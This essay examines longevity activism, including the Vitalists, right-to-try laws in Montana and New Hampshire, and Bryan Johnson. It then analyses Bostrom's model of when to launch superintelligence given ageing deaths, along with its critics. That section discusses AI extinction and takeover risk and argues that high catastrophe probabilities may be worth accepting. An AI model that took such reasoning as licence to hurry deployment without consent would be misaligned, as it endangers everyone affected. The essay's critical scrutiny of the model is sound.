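On 14 May supporters of the *Zuzalu Declaration on Longevity Biotech (LongBio)* posted it as an online petition. They wanted governments and industry to put ageing ahead of wars, authoritarianism and climate change, arguing that we can be 100 percent certain of ageing and dying.

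But a threat doesn't deserve more money just because it is certain. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on diplomacy to cut the chance of a war that would kill 10 million people from 10 percent to 5 percent. On average, that would save 500,000 lives. The same billion might save more or fewer lives if spent on ageing research, depending on whether the research worked, and the certainty of death doesn't make the research more likely to work.

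The signatories also argued that ageing populations will make pensions and health care unaffordable, and that countries that welcome the new industry will attract capital and talent. These are reasons to fund the research, but they don't show that ageing matters more than war. The signatories asked research agencies to study ageing itself instead of one disease at a time, and regulators to accept biomarkers as evidence that a treatment works. They also wanted a "right to try", which would let a doctor and patient agree on a treatment that regulators have not approved.

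### The Vitalists

Adam Gries and Nathan Cheng launched a movement called Vitalism at the same gathering. Gries had made a fortune by selling technology companies and by betting against firms that the pandemic would hurt, and Cheng had dropped out of a physics doctorate. MIT Technology Review's *Meet the Vitalists* (2026) reports that they studied the French and American revolutions and decided that nothing less would defeat death. Their Vitalist Declaration has five statements, which amount to the following:

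1. Life and health are good, death is humanity's core problem, and ageing is its main cause.
2. Ageing causes immense suffering, and science could plausibly end it.
3. Humanity should devote the necessary resources to becoming free of ageing as soon as possible.
4. I will work towards an unlimited healthy lifespan, or support others who do.
5. I will spread the message against ageing and death.

Linden and many geroscientists could accept the claims about suffering and science without agreeing to the demand for "necessary" resources, because it has no upper limit. If ending ageing took half of a country's income, a signatory would be committed to spending that much, whatever else the money could do.

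Gries has since suggested spending 1 percent of American national income on longevity, pointing out that the Apollo programme reached the moon with less. That would be six times the budget of the National Institutes of Health, but only about a third of what the United States spends on its armed forces, so even this plan would not put ageing first in the budget.

The war on cancer is a closer comparison than Apollo. In 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the moon, and the government greatly increased its spending on cancer research. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising for twenty years. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because of better treatment and partly because fewer people smoke. The money helped, but cancer is still the country's second most common cause of death.

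Gries and Cheng also looked for a place to govern. Cheng told the Zuzalu audience that five to ten thousand Vitalists could move to Rhode Island, which is close to Boston's biotechnology companies and small enough for newcomers to affect elections. They would make it a "longevity state" that might loosen the rules on clinical trials. About half a million people vote there in a presidential election, so 10,000 newcomers would make up 2 percent of voters, enough to decide some close contests for the legislature. Libertarians have tried the same strategy in New Hampshire since 2003. Several thousand have moved there, and some have won seats.

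Gries explained that the Vitalists gave up the plan because most supporters were unwilling to move to change another state's policy. That doesn't make them insincere, since each person would have given up a job and friends for a tiny share of the influence. But it does show how demanding it is to put defeating death above everything else, since even supporters who applaud the idea put their own work and families first.

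### What the new laws allow

Lobbying was easier in states where regulation was already unpopular. Montana's 2015 right-to-try law let terminally ill people take drugs that had passed a first safety trial but that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet approved. Congress passed a national version in 2018. In 2023 Montana dropped the requirement that patients be terminally ill, and in 2025 it created a licence for clinics, called experimental treatment centres, to sell such treatments. The lobbying group Alliance for Longevity Initiatives (A4LI, 2025) described Montana as the first state to do this.

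*Meet the Vitalists* gives most of the credit to A4LI and to Niklas Anzinger, who had helped run a gathering like Zuzalu in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Gries and his colleagues talked to lawmakers and suggested ideas. According to The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025), the clinic bill met little opposition in Montana's Senate but only narrowly passed its first vote in the full House.

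New Hampshire has been more cautious. Gries and Cheng say they helped pass right-to-try laws there, apparently meaning an act of August 2025 that extended right-to-try to treatments made for a single patient. Citizens Count's *HB 701 (2025)* (2025) records that the state Senate insisted on limiting that act to terminal illness. In 2026 the Senate rejected a plan for clinics like Montana's, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1734 (2026)* (2026). The House then added the plan to another bill, and the Senate refused to accept that too.

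A third measure, New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1735-FN* (2026), did pass. It extends the right to try to people with chronic and debilitating illnesses. The House approved it by 181 votes to 151, and the governor signed it in July 2026. The change can take effect no earlier than January 2027, and only if a legislative committee approves a report on whether it might make the state lose funding.

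| Law | Who can take a treatment without FDA approval |
|---|---|
| Federal law, 2018 | People with a life-threatening illness who have exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial |
| New Hampshire, 2025 | People with a terminal illness, including for treatments made for one patient |
| New Hampshire, 2026, if it takes effect | Also people with a chronic and debilitating illness who have no suitable approved treatment or trial |
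| Montana, 2023 and 2025 | Potentially any patient whose doctor recommends it |

Only Montana's law is of much use against ageing. Anzinger explains in *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* that patients there don't need a defined disease, which matters because regulators do not classify ageing as one.

The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) set rules for clinics that took effect on 25 July. Before treating anyone, a clinic needs approval from a review board of at least five people, including a Montana doctor, an expert in clinical data and an ethicist, none of whom may have a stake in the clinic. The clinic must report serious harm to the state within five days. Patients sign an agreement that includes the full text of the law protecting providers from lawsuits.

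Infinita, which Anzinger founded, set up the first review board. The board's members include Matt Kaeberlein, a well-known researcher on ageing who has often criticised unregulated longevity clinics. He thinks Montana offers a middle way between those clinics and the slow federal system, with independent review and systematic data collection.

*Meet the Vitalists* reports that some ethicists fear these laws will make unproven and possibly dangerous medicines easier to get, sometimes with little or no oversight. Testifying against the New Hampshire clinics, Lambert objected that the bill would shift financial and medical risk onto patients, some of them desperate. The worry is reasonable because a first-phase trial usually involves fewer than a hundred people and mainly tests safety and dosage. Only about one in seven drugs that pass it is eventually approved. Most of the others don't work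 well enough or have side effects that the small trial missed.

Clinics are also a poor way to find out whether a drug slows ageing. Among 200 people aged 60, about 12 would normally die within five years. If they all took a drug that cut their risk by a fifth, about 10 would die, and a difference of two deaths could easily be chance. People who can pay for experimental treatment are also likely to be healthier than average, so fewer of them would die even if the drug did nothing. A large trial in which half the volunteers get a placebo solves both problems, but people who can buy the drug have less reason to volunteer. The reports that Montana requires may still reveal serious side effects.

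### Parties and polls

Other campaigners had already tried elections. Russian activists started a Longevity Party in 2012, and the American writer Zoltan Istvan campaigned for president in a bus shaped like a coffin. In Germany, the biochemist Felix Werth founded the Party for Health Research in 2015 to demand more public money for treatments for the diseases of old age. It won about 0.2 percent of the German vote in the 2019 European election and about 0.1 percent in the 2021 federal election. It later renamed itself the Party for Rejuvenation Research.

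Having a single issue does not fully explain the party's failure, since Germany's Animal Protection Party won 1.4 percent and a seat in the same European election. Some people who want more ageing research surely voted for larger parties to avoid wasting their vote. But anyone who chose a larger party because of taxes or migration was putting those issues ahead of ageing, and the party wanted voters to put ageing first.

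Polls suggest most people are far from accepting the priority claim. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said they would not want the treatments, and 38 percent said they would. About half thought the treatments would be bad for society, and two thirds expected only the wealthy to get them. Yet 79 percent thought everyone who wanted them should be able to get them.

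People's answers about living longer depend heavily on what they imagine old age would be like. In a survey of 1,000 Americans published in 2016, Donner and colleagues asked how long people would want to live if they were guaranteed good mental and physical health, and about 80 percent chose 120 or longer. British respondents surveyed by Earp and colleagues also preferred longer lives, though they were choosing between imaginary populations. Campaigners can fairly conclude that many people object to a long decline rather than a long life.

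But people can want a treatment without wanting their government to put it first. Pew's respondents were not ranking ageing against war or poverty. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, the usual answers are the government, the economy and immigration. Campaigners seem to know they need more public support. In 2025 the Lifespan Research Institute (2025) began raising $100,000 for a group that would survey public attitudes and test which messages win support.

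### Don't Die

Bryan Johnson, who made his money in online payments and spends about $2 million a year trying to slow his own ageing, tries to win people over by presenting ageing, war and climate change all as ways of dying, rather than ranking ageing above the others. He has four principles: don't die, don't kill each other, don't destroy the planet, and align AI with not dying, so that future systems also value survival. Thompson Payton (2023), in *Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again*, quotes him telling a conference that "nothing else matters".

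He explained his reasoning in Bankless' *Bryan Johnson* (2025), an interview on a podcast about cryptocurrency. He argues that AI is about to change the world so much that nobody can predict what people will want or value, and compares us to *Homo erectus* trying to imagine penicillin. He thinks the only thing everybody agrees on is that they don't want to die right now, so people should treat existence as the highest virtue, above profit, status and power. If they did, he says, they would stop trading lives for money or territory, and AI would learn from their example.

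Like Fyodorov's common task, this would unite humanity against death, but Johnson doesn't ask anyone to share a religion. The wish not to die today is also about as widely shared as any. The difficulty is getting from that wish to the other three principles.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that the wish to live can cause war. If two groups fear each other and no government protects them, each has a reason to attack first. Hobbes thought people already valued their lives and fought anyway, so his remedy was a ruler strong enough to punish attackers. Johnson could reply that his followers would not attack, since they have also promised not to kill. But that promise is a separate moral rule, which people have to accept for reasons other than their own survival.

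People who all want to live can also disagree about whose life to save. Johnson sees the response to COVID-19 as evidence of a common goal, and in some ways it was. But people also competed for vaccines because they all wanted to survive. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

GiveWell estimates that malaria nets save one life for every $5,500 spent. At that rate, the $2 million Johnson spends on himself each year would save about 360 people if it went to nets. When an interviewer asked whether the highest virtue was the individual's existence or humanity's, he said both. Donors can't use that answer to decide what to fund when the two conflict.

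The argument in Montana was about risk. Supporters of the clinics think patients die waiting for approval, and opponents think unproven drugs will kill patients. Both sides want the patients to live, so agreeing on the value of survival would not settle how much testing to require.

Johnson also switches between talking about the survival of each person and the survival of the species. He told the podcast that the first problem is how not to die as a species, and that AI is the only question that matters. But humanity has survived for some 300,000 years even though every earlier generation has died. Someone who cared above all about the survival of the species would work on preventing nuclear war, engineered diseases and dangerous AI, and would have little reason to put ageing first.

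Johnson links health to politics by arguing that small habits change how people see the world. In *I Dined with Bryan Johnson and Didn't Die*, he says that people who look after their bodies start to ask what their children eat at school, and then how we treat the planet. He adds that anyone who chooses not to exercise or go to bed on time is approving of everything that is going on today. This may describe his own experience, but a nurse who goes to bed at eight in the morning after a night shift isn't expressing approval of anything. According to Dazed's *Is longevity dead* (2026), he now calls his own habits that bring death closer "an act of violence". Applying that standard to other people would mean blaming the poor for shorter lives that often result from their work, housing and income.

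The Italian philosopher Simona Chiodo makes a related criticism in *Technology defeating death* (2026). She argues that wealthy campaigners treat victory over ageing as the highest form of success, so that growing old looks like failure. She would rather see ageing as an experience with its own value. That view is hard to accept for someone with dementia, but her complaint about the campaigners' standard is fair, because it would count everyone who has ever died as a failure.

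The podcast's hosts asked what would happen if Vladimir Putin never died, or if Warren Buffett's fortune grew for thousands of years. Johnson suggested term limits, revolts and a regular tax on wealth, and called the problem "very easy". But some rulers have escaped their term limits, which suggests that it is harder than he claimed. He also said he would rather deal with entrenched power than be dead. Most people would make the same choice for themselves, but it would appeal less to someone imprisoned by a ruler who never died.

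### What the campaigns have worked for

The Vitalism Foundation, which Gries and Cheng founded, says it wants to make the defeat of ageing humanity's "defining priority". Its clearest political successes so far are laws that widen access to treatments. These laws take no money from defence, schools or welfare, so a legislator could vote for them while ranking ageing below every other problem the state faces.

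Many legislators probably supported expanding right-to-try for reasons other than Vitalism. When Governor Kelly Ayotte signed New Hampshire's 2025 law, she spoke of families facing the unimaginable and of unnecessary red tape, according to City of Rochester's *Governor Ayotte Signs Law Expanding Right to Try in New Hampshire* (2025). The law was about rare diseases, and the case for it was patients' freedom, which appeals to many people who have never heard of Vitalism.

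Gries and Cheng could answer that every movement begins with what it can win. British abolitionists ended the slave trade in 1807 but did not win a law against slavery in most of the empire until 1833. But ending the trade directly reduced the number of people whom traders enslaved. Selling unproven treatments brings the end of ageing closer only if the clinics produce good evidence or pay for research that does. Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State* reports that Montana requires clinics to spend 2 percent of their profits on helping low-income patients. A clinic that made $1 million in profit would set aside $20,000, which might not pay for a single gene therapy.

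Johnson's choices also fit the goal of wider access better than the claim that ending ageing should come first. He sells food and supplements, and *I Dined with Bryan Johnson and Didn't Die* reports that he prefers not to fund basic longevity research, because such investments rarely succeed and he can reach more people by promoting sleep, diet and exercise. He may be right that this does more good, since better habits would prevent many early deaths. But they will not end ageing, and de Grey's foundation has struggled to raise $5 million for its next mouse study.

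As well as access, A4LI calls in *Let's Live Better For Longer* for more federal money for ageing research, FDA standards for trials of longevity drugs, and a life expectancy target that Congress would set with a deadline. The request for research money comes closest to the claim that ageing should come first, though a government could grant it and still spend far more on other things.

The target might even draw money away from ageing research. Preventing an infant's death or a fatal overdose at 35 raises life expectancy far more than postponing a death at 85. American life expectancy is about five years below Japan's, partly because more Americans die young from overdoses, guns and car crashes. To reach the target quickly, Congress would probably start with those deaths, using methods other countries have already tried.

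## 2026: whether the hope of ending ageing justifies building advanced AI sooner

Some people now expect artificial intelligence to end ageing sooner than biologists could on their own. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in a 2024 essay that advanced AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want a worldwide ban on it.

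In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the danger of superintelligence against the deaths that would continue without it. Following the person-affecting view, he counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease soon will. As in his fable of the dragon, people die with every day of delay, but here the technology might kill the people it is meant to save.

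### The simple model

People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. Bostrom assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that a launch kills everybody immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

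(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. At a 90 percent risk of extinction, for example, life expectancy would be 140 years, more than three times what it is now.

If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest risk worth taking would be 33 percent.

These thresholds come from comparing launching now with never launching, so a risk below 97 percent could still be a good reason to wait a year. Bostrom told a critic that calling 97 percent an acceptable risk would be highly misleading, because the simple model leaves out much that matters.

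One thing it ignores is that people may care less about the distant future. Bostrom later discounts each year of life by 3 percent for every year of waiting. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years lived now, and the 40 years are worth about 18. The long life is less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 percent to 44. The same formula gives thresholds for less generous assumptions about what AI would deliver:

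| What people gain if the launch succeeds | Highest risk worth taking | The same, with a 3 percent discount |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can expect 1,400 years | 97 percent | 44 percent |
| Everyone can expect 60 years instead of 40 | 33 percent | 15 percent |
| One person in ten can expect 1,400 years, and the rest gain nothing | 77 percent | 7 percent |

The last row also applies if everyone would get the treatment but AI has only a one in ten chance of ending ageing. De Grey's record is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Bostrom's argument therefore depends heavily on how much we value years that are centuries away. Many philosophers think it irrational to care less about a year of life just because it comes later, and they would use the middle column.

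The 77 percent in that column should worry them, however, because nine people in ten would face that risk of death for no benefit. The calculation would still justify it because the tenth person gains so much. If only 3,000 billionaires got the treatment, as one critic imagined, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the highest risk worth taking would be about 1 in 80,000. Poor countries waited years for HIV drugs, so nobody can assume everyone would benefit.

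### How long to wait

Waiting to launch advanced AI may give researchers time to make it safer, but some people will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, the average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year before the launch. Suppose safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year. If the risk is now 50 percent, launching at once gives each person a 50 percent chance of surviving the launch, and waiting a year raises that to about 54 percent. If the risk is 10 percent, waiting a year lowers the chance from 90 percent to about 89 percent, because the deaths during the year outweigh the gain in safety.

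The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.0007), and r is the speed at which safety improves (0.105 when the risk falls by a tenth each year). With these values, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. If researchers could halve the risk every year, it would be best to wait until the risk was about 3 percent. If they could reduce it by only a hundredth each year, it would be best to launch at 69 percent, since people would die of old age before AI became much safer.

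The next table gives the delays Bostrom finds best when the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row after the first adds an assumption to those in the row before.

| Assumption | Starting risk 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3 percent a year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
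| Life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years add less and less value | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it makes the future benefits worth less. A better life afterwards shortens the delay because people lose more by waiting. Finally, Bostrom assumes that a life twice as long is worth only about 1.7 times as much, since few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them.

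In every row, the launch comes while the risk is still high. Even in the second row, which has the longest delays, a starting risk of 50 percent has fallen only to about 15 percent by launch. In the bottom row it has fallen to about 21 percent.

Bostrom also doubts that safety would improve at a steady pace. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study that system directly. In one scenario, they cut the risk by almost half in the first sixteen months. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best choice in the model is to use those sixteen months and then launch. Reaching that stage quickly is also better in the model, so if the technology would normally arrive in five years, people do best to build it immediately and spend the sixteen months on safety.

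He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A pause could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. He prefers the idea of a leading company using up its lead over rivals on extra precautions, although he thinks the leaders are only months ahead.

### Who gains by hurrying

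The model uses an average person, but people differ greatly in what they gain or lose by waiting. Suppose the risk of dying from an AI launch is 20 percent this year and will be 18 percent next year. A woman of 80 with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year has an 80 percent chance of surviving a launch now, but only a 78 percent chance of surviving both the year and a launch at the end of it. A healthy man of 20 raises his chance from 80 percent to 82 percent by waiting. His yearly risk of death is already as low as Bostrom expects it to be after a successful launch, so he loses almost nothing by the delay.

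Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay, because old and sick people can't wait, and poor or unhappy people have less to lose and more to gain. He answers the objection that people in poor countries are younger by noting that, on average, they can still expect fewer remaining years than people in rich ones. But medicine can already prevent many of the deaths in poor countries. A bed net would help protect a child who might die of malaria this year, without putting anyone else in danger.

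Bostrom also considers the view that old people have a weaker claim because they have already lived many years. He imagines a child of 10 and an adult of 20 who will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he thinks the child's claim to it is no stronger. This is convincing, but it is compatible with Alan Williams's version of fair innings, which compares whole lifetimes. Williams would also treat the two equally, because both can expect to die at 30.

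Bostrom also argues against a view closer to Callahan's, that a life is like a cup which about seventy years will fill. If that were true, old people would gain little from the launch of superintelligence and young people would have a lot to lose, so the best delay would be much longer. He replies that people believe it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that many old people in poor health want to go on living, but it doesn't show whether a nine-hundredth year would matter as much to someone as a thirtieth.

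### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom's model gives that no weight, though his best-known earlier work gave it overwhelming weight. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he calculated how many people could live around the stars in our region of the universe, and found that each second of delay in settling the region loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future lives, while extinction would lose them all. He concluded that, on the total view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

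In the essay, Bostrom also wrote that people who care only about those who exist or will exist anyway should balance safety against speed, because existing people would have to survive long enough to benefit. His 2026 paper works out this case in detail, so he has mostly changed the question he is addressing rather than his answer.

The difference greatly affects how long to wait. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, while war, engineered diseases and other dangers give humanity a 0.1 percent chance of extinction in each year before superintelligence arrives. Someone who wanted only to maximise humanity's chance of survival would wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI had fallen to about 1 percent, instead of nine years, when it would still be 19 percent.

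*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* attracted dozens of comments on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, compared the person-affecting stance to that of a sociopath who will kill anyone to stay alive. He asked readers to apply the argument to earlier generations. Suppose people in 1800 had an average of 30 years left, and somebody offered them a device with a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95 percent chance of killing them all. Using it would raise their life expectancy from 30 years to 70, so it would be the better choice under the simple model, but probably nobody born since would have existed.

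Bostrom answered that governments care mostly about living citizens. They spend far less on storing nuclear waste safely than on services for people today, and they leave debts to their successors. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. He is right, and another commenter's calculation shows how much depends on this distinction.

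The commenter reran Bostrom's first model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20 percent risk from AI that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk would be about 6 percent, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. Launching at once was no longer the best choice in any of the cases where Bostrom had recommended it, and every delay grew by at least four years.

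### What living people want

An argument limited to living people should still take account of what they want. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting years of life leaves out these wishes. Bostrom had discussed love for children, which favours a longer delay, but he thinks it is roughly offset by love for parents, who need the technology soon. But a couple who hope for grandchildren also care about people who do not exist yet, and no opposing wish offsets that. Bostrom acknowledged to Kulveit that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, which he has not done.

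The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!* He expects that most ordinary people would think it crazy to accept even a 1 percent chance of AI killing everyone in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but even if people misunderstand their own interests, he won't accept a kind that offers them long lives at a 95 percent risk of killing them all.

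Häggström's own standard is informed consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, but he doesn't require everyone to, since that would amount to a ban. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. The surgery comparison supports Häggström. Operating on an unwilling patient is wrong even if the operation is likely to help, and failed surgery, unlike an AI catastrophe, doesn't kill people who were never in the hospital. It is also unclear whether a majority would agree. Most of the Americans Pew surveyed in 2013 did not want to live to 120, even though they were not asked to accept a risk of extinction.

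Bostrom told Kulveit that analysing the trade-offs doesn't settle who should decide, just as a patient can take medical advice and still make the final choice. He also expects that the decision will not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process, so he wants to know which way to push it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it would not excuse a company that used the result to launch advanced AI without asking anyone.

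Häggström and Kulveit both expect such use. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and forget the restrictions, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted the abstract, which mentions the person-affecting stance but also says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Readers would need to know what the stance excludes to see how much that quotation leaves out.

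Another objection on LessWrong starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that x could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills. On that reading, the simple model rates a 97 percent risk of killing everyone the same as a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the plan monstrous, even though, unlike extinction, it would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that the model measures only life expectancy, and that killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. But superintelligence has to be built, and its developers would know that building it might kill people.

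The commenter cousin_it added that some outcomes would be worse than extinction. A few powerful people who controlled superintelligence could use it to keep everyone else in servitude, perhaps for centuries if they also ended ageing. The model doesn't include this outcome. A 10 percent chance of 1,400 years as bad as Bostrom's are good would cancel out a 10 percent chance of the good ones, so even a modest risk of this kind would lower his thresholds.

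### Ageing research as a reason to wait

In Bostrom's model, the reason to hurry is the number of people who die each year. He accepts that a breakthrough against ageing from any other source would make the best delay considerably longer. If people were confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years and launch a much safer superintelligence, since most people would still be alive.

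According to the formula for the best launch date, if treatments cut the average death rate to a tenth of its present level, people would do best to wait until the risk from AI had fallen below 2 percent, rather than 19 percent. If the risk started at 50 percent and fell by a tenth each year, they would wait about 32 years instead of nine. Someone who fears AI therefore has a reason to support ageing research even without wanting to live for ever.

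A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom models progress in AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely a longevity breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that technical progress on longevity has been slow and that treatments might be too expensive to have much effect worldwide. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he sees as another reason to hold any pause in AI development as late as possible.

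Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, suggested cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It should appeal to someone who would accept a high risk of death for a chance at a very long life, since it kills nobody if it fails. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but few have signed up, and he considers the social obstacles formidable.

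The drugs that researchers expect soon would barely change the calculation. One that added three years to everyone's life would lengthen the nine-year wait by about seven months.
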